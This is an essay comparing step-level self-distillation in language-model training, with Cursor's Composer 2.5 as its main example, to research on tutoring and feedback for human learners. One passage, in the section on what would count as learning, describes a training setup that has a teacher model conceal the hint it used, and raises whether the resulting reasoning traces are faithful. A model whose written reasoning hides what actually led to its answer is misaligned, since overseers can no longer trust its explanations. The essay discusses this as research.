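# Does Step-by-Step Correction in Training Teach Language Models to Reason or to Depend on Hints?

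## How a model is corrected at a single step

Step-level correction trains a language model by aiming the training signal at one step of an attempt, such as a faulty line of algebra or a bad command. The more common method gives the whole attempt a single score. The correction often draws on a hint, which is extra text that makes a better step more likely but is not available when people use the model. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns a skill that works without the hint or an imitation that fails without it. Most of the controlled studies date from 2026 and use small open models on mathematics, so their results may not hold for larger models or other kinds of work.

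The software company Cursor used this training on Composer 2.5, a large commercial model released in May 2026. The model works as a coding agent, calling tools to read files, run commands and make edits. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a call to a tool that does not exist. The model receives a "Tool not found" error and carries on, often making many valid calls. In training, Cursor returns to the turn with the bad call and inserts a short reminder that lists the available tools. With the reminder in its context, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. Cursor then adjusts the model's weights so that it makes the same predictions without the reminder. This correction applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the full attempt. Cursor also used the method to train the model's coding style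 and how it communicates.

Cursor published no test that isolates what this method contributed. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and on harder ones. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, puts the model third on an independent index of coding agents, with 63 points against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, but that score reflects the whole system, not this method alone. Cursor's announcement of its next model, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026), does not mention textual feedback. Composer 2.5 therefore shows how the method works at scale, but evidence on what it teaches has to come from smaller public experiments.

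### One score for a long attempt

A rollout is a model's complete attempt at a task, including its written reasoning and any actions. Reinforcement learning usually gives each rollout an outcome reward, a single score that depends only on whether the final result is right. For a coding task, the score might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of the many decisions in the rollout led to the result. Cursor's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. One call to a missing tool among hundreds of good calls hardly changes the final reward, so the reward does little to discourage it.

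This problem occurs in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several attempts, or rollouts, at the same task and compares their rewards. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form in which each rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, and every token in the rollout receives that same number. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two pass, so the average reward is 0.25. Every token in the two passing attempts gets +0.75, including any bad tool call that didn't stop the attempt from passing, while every token in the six failing attempts gets −0.25, including the sound steps before the error.

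Harmful steps turn up more often in failing attempts than in passing ones, so much of this noise averages out, but only over many attempts. If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all eight pass, since every advantage is again 0. The model is therefore most likely to learn nothing from the hardest problems, where it has the most room to improve.

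Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, deliberately produced this stall by cutting the number of turns a customer-service agent could take during training, so that most rollouts ran out of turns before succeeding. Progress with GRPO flattened, but the agent kept improving with a method that generated a short diagnosis of each turn and trained on those diagnoses, since a failed turn can have a useful diagnosis even when no attempt succeeds.

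### A better-informed copy as the teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the word-by-word predictions of another, the teacher. The teacher is ordinarily a larger model. In self-distillation it is the student itself, or a copy, with privileged information added to its context: an answer, a worked solution, an error message, a critique. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method in mathematics, describe this teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed." Training goes in a loop:

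1. The student attempts the problem without help.
2. The trainer gives the teacher the problem, the privileged information and the student's attempt. At each position in the attempt, the teacher produces a probability for every possible next token. It writes nothing of its own.
3. The trainer measures the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's at each position.
4. The trainer adjusts the student's weights to shrink the gap, while holding the teacher's probabilities fixed. Otherwise the gap could also close from the other side, with the teacher drifting toward the student and ignoring the hint.

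This loop doesn't need a successful attempt, or a second attempt for comparison. It also isn't limited to correcting one step. Hübotter and colleagues apply the correction to every token of a rollout, as do Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, where the teacher sees a reference solution. Step-level correction adds a choice of where in the rollout to apply it.

Cursor did not test that choice, but *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did, on an agent with 4 billion parameters. The model reads its own failed attempt, picks out at most three turns that caused the failure, and writes feedback for each. On BFCL v3, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the model succeeded 25.94% of the time before this training. Training on feedback across the whole failed attempt raised this to 30.78%, and training only on the selected turns raised it to 41.88%. The paper's explanation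 is that a mistake leads the student into situations a well-informed model would never have reached, where the teacher's predictions are a poor guide. The result supports Cursor's design, though the model tested is much smaller than Composer 2.5, which has about a trillion parameters.

### The arithmetic at one token

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A student model is about to name a tool. The teacher is the same model with a list of the available tools in its context.

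| Next token | Student | Hinted teacher | Student minus teacher | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 0.70 | 0.05 | +0.65 | Down |
| Valid tool | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.65 | Up |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | None |

A standard measure of the gap is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each option, take the teacher's probability and multiply it by the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability over the student's, then add up the results:

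0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.20) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ −0.13 + 1.23 + 0 = 1.10 nats

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree.

To reduce the divergence, training changes the student's logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Robert and Qader show that the slope of the divergence with respect to each logit is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training moves against the slope, so the missing tool's logit falls and the valid tool's rises by the same amount. If a trainer could subtract these differences from the logits directly, a single update would take the student from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12, putting the valid tool slightly ahead. Real training instead changes the weights that produce the logits, in much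 smaller steps. The model also uses those weights for every other prediction, so a correction on one turn can improve or worsen its behavior elsewhere.

Some methods swap the student and teacher in the formula, which gives about 1.56 nats here. The forward version pushes the student to cover every option to which the teacher assigns substantial probability, and the reverse version pushes it to concentrate on one. Zhao and colleagues report better results with the forward version, while Yeo and colleagues use the reverse. Cursor does not state which it used.

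The example also assumes that the hint bears on the choice of tool, but much feedback does not. In one case from Liu and colleagues, an agent looked up a customer using a made-up name instead of asking. The system replied only that it had found no such user. A teacher that saw this reply gave the name a lower probability but barely changed the probability of the tool. Across all the turns with a wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for only 2.2% of the gap between student and teacher when the teacher saw the system's response, compared with 37.6% when it saw a written diagnosis of the mistake. The correction therefore depends on the hint as well as on picking the right turn, because the hint determines which tokens within the turn the training changes.

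### Where the help enters

The simplest way to help a student model is to put a hint in its prompt, which requires no change to its weights. Yeo and colleagues tested this on an agent that had already failed a task. They replayed the failed attempt up to the bad turn, inserted feedback there and let the agent continue. This raised success on BFCL v3 by 8.67 percentage points over the same procedure without feedback. Giving the same feedback at the start of a new attempt added 2.68 points. In both cases, the agent had the feedback in its prompt when it was tested. If training rewards a model for attempts made with hints in its prompt, the model may simply get better at using hints.

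Help can also be part of the text that a model learns to reproduce. An earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), has a model write explanations, keeps those that reach the correct answer and trains the model on them word for word. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) blends help with reasoning further by inserting hints partway through an existing chain of thought. Its prompts specify that the hints be written in the first person, like a solver's working notes ("Let me..."). A model that trains on such a text learns to produce the hint itself, as if the idea had been its own. That may be what the trainer wants, provided the model can come up with the idea when nobody supplies it. The model also learns to copy any errors in the help. Liu and colleagues checked 75 of their automatically written hints by hand and found about a third wrong or useless. Training the agent to imitate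 the corrected actions in such hints raised its success rate from 27.2% to 29.1%. Using the same hints only to inform a teacher raised it to 34.9%.

Composer 2.5 uses that last arrangement, in which the hint enters only the teacher's context. The student neither reads the hint nor is trained to write it, so a bad hint distorts some probabilities but gives the student no text to copy. The hint's content still reaches the student through those probabilities, and the student can learn to copy help it never sees. When Liu and colleagues gave the teacher a complete successful attempt at the same task, training lowered the agent's success rate from 27.2% to 22.5% on the customer-service tasks and from 21.8% to 17.4% on a simulated shopping site. The teacher favored actions that matched the successful attempt, even where the student's situation called for something else.

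### What would count as learning

In the missing-tool example, the list of tools may also appear at the start of the session, as it commonly does for coding agents. Training might then make the model more likely to consult that list, which would help in any project, or more likely to use one particular tool name. Both changes shrink the divergence on the corrected turn, and both look like success until the tools change. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside that turn.

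The minimum evidence that a model has learned to reason is good performance without the hint. If a gain disappears when the hint is removed, the model depends on the hint. Research on people similarly distinguishes doing well with help from lasting learning. Success without the hint could still come from memorized answers, so the model also needs to be tested on new problems. Improvement on new problems without help is called transfer, and it is a matter of degree. Liu and colleagues trained their agent on retail customer service and then tested it on airline bookings, where its success rate rose from 12.0% to 19.6%. The airline tasks require different tools and rules, so a tendency to use particular retail tools is unlikely to explain the gain.

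An average score can also hide a drop in the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both average 50%, but over eight attempts per problem, the first still solves only half of them at least once, and the second solves nearly all. The share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts is called pass@k. If training raises the average while pass@k falls, the model has become more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others. Robert and Qader call this narrowing collapse and treat it as the central danger of self-distillation.

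Dependence can also show in the reasoning trace, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model might answer correctly without help and still write like someone who has seen the solution, skipping checks that an unaided solver needs. The training setup can encourage this. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) tell their teacher to "silently apply the correction" and not to acknowledge the hint, so the student learns from predictions that use a correction and conceal its source. Accuracy scores cannot establish whether the resulting trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer.

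Small gains need careful interpretation. Robert and Qader point out that AIME, a popular mathematics test, has only thirty questions, so one more correct answer adds over three points. They also note that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as fifteen points. Even a random training signal can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models. Robert and Qader therefore ask for repeated runs, tests on other model families, and a comparison with an empty or random hint.

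Yu and Gorlla compared specific and generic hints by training a 20-billion-parameter model on financial word problems, at the first wrong step of each failed attempt. In one version the teacher received a specific critique of the step, and in the other it received only the sentence "Your mistake is conceptual." Accuracy on 238 hard test problems rose from 69.16% to 72.19% with the specific critique and to 72.52% with the generic sentence. The study is small, with roughly 25 training problems per pass, and the confidence intervals before and after training overlap. Still, the result casts some doubt on the view that the model learns from the content of a hint, because the generic sentence contained nothing specific to the problem.

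Results like these have three competing interpretations. One is that targeted correction teaches a model to reason, because it shows the model a better step at the point where its reasoning went wrong. Another is that the model learns to imitate a better-informed version of itself, and so comes to depend on information it will not have when it is used. The third is that correction mostly draws out abilities the model already had, which would explain why a hint containing almost no information can work as well as a detailed one.

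## When step-by-step help teaches human learners

Researchers who study tutoring usually teach groups of students in different ways and then test them all without help. They report the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect size of 1 would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

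### The two-sigma claim

The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom argued in a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem," that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces the number to experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children in grades 4, 5 and 8 to whole-class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning," which added feedback and further testing to whole-class teaching. After three weeks, the tutored children outscored the whole-class group by about two standard deviations.

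But the tutored children also got correction and retesting, which the whole-class group did not. Those who scored below 80% on a unit quiz (90% in Burke's study) were corrected on the concepts they had missed and then took a second quiz with new questions. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored students scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first. The mastery-learning group, which had the correction and retesting but no tutor, finished about 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the whole-class group, so roughly half of Bloom's effect came from correction and retesting.

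The tests also inflated the result because they covered only the three weeks' material, in subjects the children had never studied. In 1982, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled 65 tutoring studies and found an average effect of 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests written by the experimenters, but 0.27 on broader standardized tests. The overall average was about 0.33. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomized studies in 2020 and found an average of 0.37, with no study reaching two standard deviations. Bloom's number was far too high as a general estimate, though his students' data suggest how much a learner can gain from correction followed by another attempt.

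### Answers, steps and parts of steps

Human tutors seem to have an advantage over most teaching software because they can step in at any point in a student's reasoning. In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* ("ITS" stands for intelligent tutoring systems), VanLehn (2011) tested whether this matters by pooling studies of tutors that respond at different levels of detail. An answer-based system responds only to the final answer. A step-based system responds to each line of work, such as an equation in a physics problem. A substep-based system holds a typed conversation about the reasoning within a step.

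Help with individual steps should work better than help with whole problems, because each step involves fewer inferences. A student who learns only that the final answer is wrong has to search a long chain of inferences for the mistake, much as an outcome reward doesn't show which part of a rollout went wrong. If the student learns which step is wrong, there are only a few inferences to check. Similarly, a hint may prompt an inference or two, which is enough to finish a step but rarely a whole problem.

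| Kind of tutoring | Average effect compared with no tutoring | Number of effects pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 165 |
| Step-based | 0.76 | 28 |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human tutor | 0.79 | 10 |

The effect more than doubles from answer-based to step-based tutoring, and then finer help adds little. The low figure for substep tutoring may reflect differences between the pooled studies, which used different students and tests, so direct comparisons are safer. Eleven direct comparisons gave substep tutoring an average advantage of 0.16 over step-based tutoring, but none was statistically reliable on its own. Human tutors beat step-based systems by an average of 0.21 in ten comparisons, three of them reliable. Only two comparisons directly tested step-based against answer-based tutoring, with an average advantage of 0.40 for steps, so there is less evidence for that difference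 than the table suggests. LearnLab's *Plateau study*, a proposal to test the pattern, notes that its researchers knew of no single experiment that compared human tutors, an intelligent tutoring system and answer-based software.

VanLehn calls this leveling-off the interaction plateau. Some of the best evidence for it comes from experiments that kept the content of the help the same. Andes, a step-based physics tutor, responds to a conceptual error with a short text. A version called Andes-Atlas used questions to draw the same content out of the student, such as asking what acceleration is a change in. The conversation did better in the first study, but the content had not been properly matched. In three later studies, with 12 to 26 students each, the conversation did no better than the text, and in one it did slightly worse. Seven other experiments, on explaining physics in words, compared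 human tutors, two conversational systems and a step-based one. The one exception to the plateau in these experiments was that human tutors did better than the step-based system when students who had never taken college physics worked on material written for students who had.

The plateau probably occurs because most students can fix a single step once they know it is wrong. More detailed help then supplies inferences they would have made anyway. This would also explain the exception, since beginners working on material above their level may be unable to fill the gaps within a step.

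A later meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), pooled 50 controlled evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching, close to VanLehn's figure for step-based systems. As with Bloom's experiments, the gain depended heavily on whether the test was locally written or standardized.

### How a Cognitive Tutor corrects a step

Cognitive Tutors, a family of step-based systems from Carnegie Mellon University, give this kind of correction. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reviews their first ten years. Each tutor can solve the exercises itself, using small rules that link a goal to an action. One geometry rule is, in effect, "if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, set out to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent." The tutor also has rules for common mistakes.

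An early Cognitive Tutor taught the programming language LISP. In one exercise, the student writes a function that takes a number, such as 8, and returns the list of whole numbers from 1 to 8. The instructions say to count down. As the student types, the tutor compares each symbol with the moves that its rules allow:

1. If the symbol lies on a path to a correct solution, the tutor stays silent.
2. Suppose the student starts the counter at 1, which would be right for counting up. The tutor rejects the symbol and displays a message. It explains that the counter can't start from the same value every time and asks how the function receives its starting value.
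3. The student tries again. If the student makes the same type of error three times, or makes two errors that the tutor doesn't recognize, the tutor supplies the correct next step and an explanation.

Students can also ask for help, which these systems usually give as a sequence of hints. The first hint typically states a goal. *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (VanLehn, Siler and colleagues, 2003) gives the example "Try drawing the acceleration of the car." Later hints give more information, and the last one, called the bottom-out hint, may give the answer.

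The tutor also has to decide when a student has had enough practice. According to *multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026), it tracks the knowledge needed for each step and keeps choosing problems until the student has mastered all of it. The LISP tutor did this with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 40% chance that a student knows a rule. Students who know it get the step right 90% of the time, and those who don't get it right 20% of the time by guessing. After one correct step, the chance that this student knows the rule is

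(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

After one correct step, there is therefore still a one-in-four chance that the student was guessing, ignoring anything the student learned from the step itself. Several correct steps on different problems are much better evidence.

### When feedback comes, and what it contains

The LISP tutor let researchers change the feedback while keeping the lessons the same. In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) divided 55 students among four versions of the tutor. The standard version interrupted at every error and required a correction. The second showed errors in bold type and let the student decide how to respond. The third checked the code only on request, and the fourth gave no advice, although students could still run their programs.

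During practice, the students with immediate feedback were right 83% of the time on their first use of a rule, compared with about 60% in the other groups. They were also slower, perhaps because the tutor reacted so strongly to mistakes. The four groups did not differ significantly on the written test that followed, so accuracy with the tutor was a poor guide to what the students could do without it.

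These were the first two lessons of the course, and most students could have finished them alone. Anderson and colleagues report a clear difference in a longer experiment, which ran through five lessons, up to much harder material. The three groups with feedback averaged 55%, 55% and 58% on the tests, while the group without it averaged 43%. Students without feedback failed to solve a quarter of the exercises and took about three times as long as those with immediate feedback. Anderson and colleagues conclude that test scores depend mainly on which exercises a student manages to solve and understand. On that account, feedback helps students learn by getting them to a working solution, and its timing mostly affects how long they take. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, also found that immediate feedback was fastest and that the three groups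 with a tutor did equally well on tests.

Giving students control over feedback made less difference than one might expect, because only 3 of the 11 students in the 1990 experiment's on-request group ever asked the tutor to check their code. Help seemed to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker students. Among students with no tutor, each extra point on the rest of the course's tests was associated with 1.27 extra points on the test after the experiment, compared with 0.68 among those who got immediate feedback. These slopes are rough because the groups were small, but the pattern makes sense if weaker students are the ones who get stuck without help.

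Explanations of errors had little lasting effect. In another LISP experiment, some students received an explanation of each error and others learned only that they had made one. Those with explanations fixed 65% of their errors on the first try, compared with 38% for the others. On a quiz immediately afterward, they scored 90% and the others 91%. On the final exam, the scores were 76% and 80%. Neither test difference was statistically significant. Yu and Gorlla later found a similar result with a language model, in which a generic sentence about a mistake worked as well as a specific critique.

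The geometry tutor gave a different result. J. McKendree found no lasting benefit from its original error messages, but after she rewrote them to fit the specific problems, students also did better on the final test. The new messages filled gaps in students' knowledge of geometry, while some students who didn't get them finished the exercises with their misunderstandings uncorrected. Anderson and colleagues think the two results are compatible. The LISP students practiced until they reached a high level with or without explanations, so explanations mostly saved them time. The geometry students had a fixed set of problems, so any benefit had to appear in their scores. If they are right, an experiment can miss the value of explanations when it gives everyone enough practice to learn without them.

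### Worked examples and self-explanation

A Cognitive Tutor lets the student try a step before it helps. A worked example gives the whole solution first. Matuschak, in *Sweller, J., & Cooper, G. A. (1985)*, a page of research notes, identifies that paper as apparently the first to suggest the worked-example effect: beginners often learn more from studying solutions than from spending the same effort on solving problems. John Sweller and Graham Cooper worked with algebra problems, for which an example might look like this:

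Solve (a + b)/c = d for a.
Multiply both sides by c: a + b = cd.
Subtract b from both sides: a = cd − b.

The student then solves a similar problem, such as (p + q)/r = s for p.

Without the example, a beginner often uses means-ends analysis. The student compares the equation with the goal, looks for a move that reduces the difference, makes it, and compares again. This can produce the right answer, but the student has to keep the goal, the current equation and several possible moves in working memory, which can hold only a little at once. According to cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed after the 1985 paper, this search leaves too little capacity for noticing what the problem has in common with others. Here the general pattern is to undo the division and then the addition. Psychologists call such a stored pattern a schema. In Sweller and Cooper's first experiment, more experienced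 students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods, as one would expect if they had more schemas. The advantage of worked examples applies mainly to beginners and can reverse as people gain experience.

Students can also copy the steps of an example without understanding them, and VanLehn observed that students using Andes tended to do this. LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* raises a related concern, that solving problems with a Cognitive Tutor may not focus students on the underlying principles. Self-explanation addresses both concerns. Students who work out for themselves why each step follows tend to learn more, an effect that Michelene Chi and colleagues first described in 1989 in students learning physics. In the algebra example, a student might reason that c divides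 the whole left side, so multiplying by c has to come before subtracting b. That reason applies to equations with other letters and numbers, and it also shows when the order of the steps should change.

It is less clear that the explanation has to come from the student. VanLehn and colleagues cite several studies in which students' own explanations worked better than the tutor's, and one in which students did best when they explained first and got the tutor's explanation only when they were stuck. Yet when Chi and colleagues compared the two directly in 2001, students learned as much from tutors who could only prompt them to explain, without adding any content, as from tutors who gave explanations. Those students had a textbook in front of them, so they could look up content the tutors left out.

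### Learning at an impasse

VanLehn and colleagues studied why some moments in a tutoring session lead to learning and others don't. They analyzed about 125 hours of sessions in which two experienced tutors helped college students with physics problems. The students took the same test before and after tutoring, with items designed to check one or two principles each. The researchers could then identify principles a student had missed on the first test, find where those principles came up during tutoring, and see whether the student used them on the second test.

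They were especially interested in impasses, which are moments when a student makes an error, gets stuck, or does the right thing while expressing doubt.

| How the principle first came up | Cases | Student learned the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Student reached an impasse | 62 | 33 (53%) |
| Tutor applied the principle | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Student applied it correctly without doubt | 19 | 2 (11%) |

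Students rarely learned without reaching an impasse, though reaching one didn't guarantee learning. The students in the last row got the step right, but most of these cases involved treating two objects that move together as one, which the problem's wording strongly implied they should do. The students followed that cue and then mostly failed to use the principle on the test.

The study was observational, so it can't rule out that some principles were both easier to learn and more likely to produce an impasse. The pattern was clear for two of the principles. For two others, nearly every case began with an impasse, which left little to compare, and a fifth principle was excluded because the test item didn't match what the tutors had taught. Still, the result gives tutors a reason to let students try a step before demonstrating it.

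As in the LISP experiments, explanations made less difference than one might expect. For one principle, students learned more often when the tutor stated the general rule, that an object slowing down in a straight line accelerates in the direction opposite to its motion. For a kinematics equation, students learned more when the tutor explained why their version was wrong, and less when the tutor gave a mathematical derivation. Other kinds of explanation had no measurable benefit, although there were too few cases to rule one out. VanLehn and colleagues suggest that a tutor's comments may work mainly by getting students to think harder with knowledge they already have. This resembles the view that correction draws out a language model's existing abilities. They recommend that tutors let students reach an impasse, ask them to find and explain the right step, and explain it only if that fails.

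This advice seems to conflict with the worked-example effect, since a worked example shows the step before the student can get stuck. The difference probably lies in what the students already knew. VanLehn and colleagues studied people who had covered the material earlier in the semester and could solve some problems but still made errors. An impasse gave them a reason to revise what they knew. A complete beginner may have nothing to revise, and may search for the next step without finding it.

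### When correction should teach

These studies predict that correcting a step will teach best when the learner already has most of the relevant knowledge, has tried the step and run into trouble, and can tell which step went wrong. Learners who can't fix the step themselves need an explanation of what they're missing. LearnLab's *Tutoring feedback* places such tutoring between a worked example and unaided practice, because the tutor withholds the solution at first and gives more help after an error. The problem of deciding how much help to give, and when, is known as the assistance dilemma.

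The learner also has to perform the step. The LISP tutor's editor filled in parentheses and other syntax, and students could then choose the right code but had some trouble with syntax when they worked without the editor. They had finished many correct programs without practicing syntax. Cursor's correction, by comparison, doesn't require the model to redo the faulty turn and continue from there.

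Gains also depend on how well practice matches later use. Anderson and colleagues found that students who used their algebra tutor did no better than students who didn't, and they attributed this mainly to the interface. The tutor laid out algebra in linked boxes, while the test used ordinary lines of equations on paper, and students could not easily see how the two corresponded. The same group got good results with tutors whose exercises looked more like the test.

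Learning can carry over to a new subject when the help teaches a method that applies there too. VanLehn describes an experiment with Pyrenees, a tutor that required students to solve probability problems by a fixed strategy: pick an unknown quantity, choose a principle that contains it, write the equation, and repeat for any new unknowns. A comparison group learned probability with Andes, which didn't teach a strategy. The Pyrenees group did better on the probability test, with an effect size of 1.17. Both groups then learned physics with Andes, and the Pyrenees group finished ahead by 1.28 standard deviations. The strategy was a form of means-ends analysis, a kind of search that slows beginners down, according to cognitive load theory. Searching may do less harm when a tutor keeps track of the goals, and the students here seem to have learned a method they could use after it was no longer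 required.

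## When help makes human learners dependent

Help can also raise a learner's scores while it lasts and leave the learner no better off, or worse off, once it stops. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance from learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) measure performance during practice and learning by what people later remember or can apply to new tasks. Their review describes practice scores as an often unreliable guide to learning. People can learn without visibly improving, or improve in practice without learning much, and some ways of practicing raise performance while reducing learning, or the reverse. Learners often miss this because they take good performance in practice as a sign that the skill will last.

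The LISP tutor gave a mild example of the difference between performance and learning. Students with immediate feedback made fewer errors during practice but did no better on the test. A language model's accuracy with a hint in its prompt likewise measures performance, as does a shrinking gap between student and teacher during self-distillation.

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on Cognitive Tutors, named the assistance dilemma. Learners waste time on dead ends if they get too little help, but with too much they can finish the work without doing the thinking that would have taught them something. Advocates of direct instruction worry more about the first problem, and advocates of discovery learning worry more about the second. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* quotes their view that neither side will turn out to be right in general. Koedinger and Aleven propose treating help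 as having several dimensions and looking for the best level on each, given the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows.

### Clicking through to the answer

Cognitive Tutors give general hints before the bottom-out hint on the assumption that students will read them and try to use them, but many students don't. Sale and Muldner, in *Learning with an algebra computer tutor*, describe students who request hints in quick succession, skip the general ones and copy the answer from the last. Ryan Baker and colleagues called this "gaming the system" in a 2004 study of classrooms that used tutoring software. Gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behavior they observed, even after they accounted for students' prior knowledge.

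*Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, cites data from Aleven's group in which 30% of students' actions were rapid requests for one hint after another, with too little time between them to read the text. The group then wrote a computer model of sensible help-seeking that flagged departures from it, such as asking for a hint without reading the last one. In one study the model flagged 17% of actions as errors. Students who made more of these errors improved less between the first test and the last, with a correlation of −0.42.

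Roll and colleagues tried to correct bad help-seeking with the Help Tutor, an addition to the geometry tutor that responded when students misused hints. Students who used it asked for the bottom-out hint less often, and a month after the second of two units they still spent about 12 seconds reading a hint, compared with 8 seconds in the control group. But they learned no more geometry than the control group in either of two studies. Roll and colleagues suggest that students who don't care about geometry may both misuse hints and learn little, in which case the misuse isn't what causes the poor learning. They also suggest that the Help Tutor may have got students to spend longer on a hint without getting them to think about its content.

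Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, questioned whether going straight to the answer is misuse. A bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, can serve as a worked example, so a student who clicks through to it and then works out why the answer is right may be learning efficiently.

To test this, they needed to know how long students thought about each answer, which the tutor's logs didn't record directly. They estimated it in two parts:

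- Thinking before typing is the time between seeing the hint and entering the answer, minus the time the student needs to type.
- Thinking afterward shows up as a delay on the next step. It is the extra time the student takes there, compared with steps that follow one solved without a bottom-out hint.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a student enters the answer 8 seconds after the hint, needs 1 second to type, and takes 11 seconds on the next step instead of the usual 7. The estimate is (8 − 1) + (11 − 7) = 11 seconds. Shih and colleagues used each student's median over many hints so that a chat with a neighbor would not distort the figure.

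Students who spent longer thinking about bottom-out hints learned more. The correlation with learning gain was 0.48 among 18 students who used the ordinary tutor and 0.41 among 19 who also had to justify their answers. Total time with the tutor had a weaker correlation of 0.23 in the first group. The groups were small, and more motivated students may both think longer and learn more, but the finding fits the failure of the Help Tutor. How students use help may matter more than whether it contains the answer.

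Sale and Muldner ran one of the few experiments that compare the two kinds of hint directly. They built one version of an algebra tutor that told students exactly which equation to enter, and another that gave only general hints, such as which variable to move and by what operation. Among the 47 students in the analysis, the two groups scored almost the same on the final test. Students who requested more general hints tended to learn more, but the number of hints had little relation to learning among students who were told the exact equation.

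Whether the student asks for help may also matter. In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan gave eighth-graders hints automatically after each error on one algebra topic and only on request on another. Scores rose by about 14 percentage points with hints on request and 4 points with automatic ones, an effect size of 0.35. However, the 61 students in the analysis were used to requesting hints, and the experiment took one class period and tested them on the same questions before and after. It is only weak evidence against automatic correction, the only kind a language model receives in self-distillation.

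### Feedback after every attempt

In a 1984 review of research on movement, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed a more general theory of dependence, called the guidance hypothesis. Someone practicing a movement can judge it by how it felt or by what an instructor reports afterward. If the report comes after every attempt, it guides the learner to the right movement, but the learner may come to rely on it and never learn to judge the movement by feel. If the hypothesis is right, frequent feedback should improve performance during practice and worsen it on a later test without feedback.

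Carolee Winstein and Schmidt reported this kind of result in 1990. Participants practiced moving a lever in a set pattern. Some received feedback after every attempt, and others after half of their attempts, with the feedback becoming rarer as practice went on. Both groups did about equally well in practice, but a day later, without feedback, the group that had received less was more accurate. Textbooks came to present the idea as a basic principle of motor learning.

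The wider evidence does not support the hypothesis. In *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (2021), McKay, Hussien and colleagues pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reducing feedback during practice, immediately afterward or on a delayed test. They also did not find the predicted change between the earlier measurements and the delayed one. The hypothesis could still be right, because the studies varied widely and were "severely underpowered," meaning too small to detect an effect reliably. The 75 comparisons averaged only about 30 participants each.

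An earlier review by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) also failed to confirm the reversal as a general phenomenon, finding it only with particular laboratory tasks and extensive practice. They concluded only that learners do not need feedback after every attempt, not that such feedback harms them. This research gives little reason to expect that correcting many of a model's turns will by itself make the model dependent on correction.

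### Help that suits one learner and hinders another

There is better evidence that the right amount of help depends on what the learner already knows. Someone who already knows a method gains nothing from a worked example of it and has to spend effort reconciling its steps with a solution that would have come easily. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect, because help that benefits beginners can harm more experienced learners.

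Experiments reported in a 2001 paper compared apprentices in mechanical trades who studied worked examples with others who solved problems. Those who studied examples did better at first, but the advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience, and eventually those who solved problems did better. Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues pooled 60 experiments on this effect in *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (2025). Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while those with more knowledge did better with less help, by about 0.43. The average effect of help in a mixed group could therefore be close to zero even when help makes a large difference to both kinds of learner.

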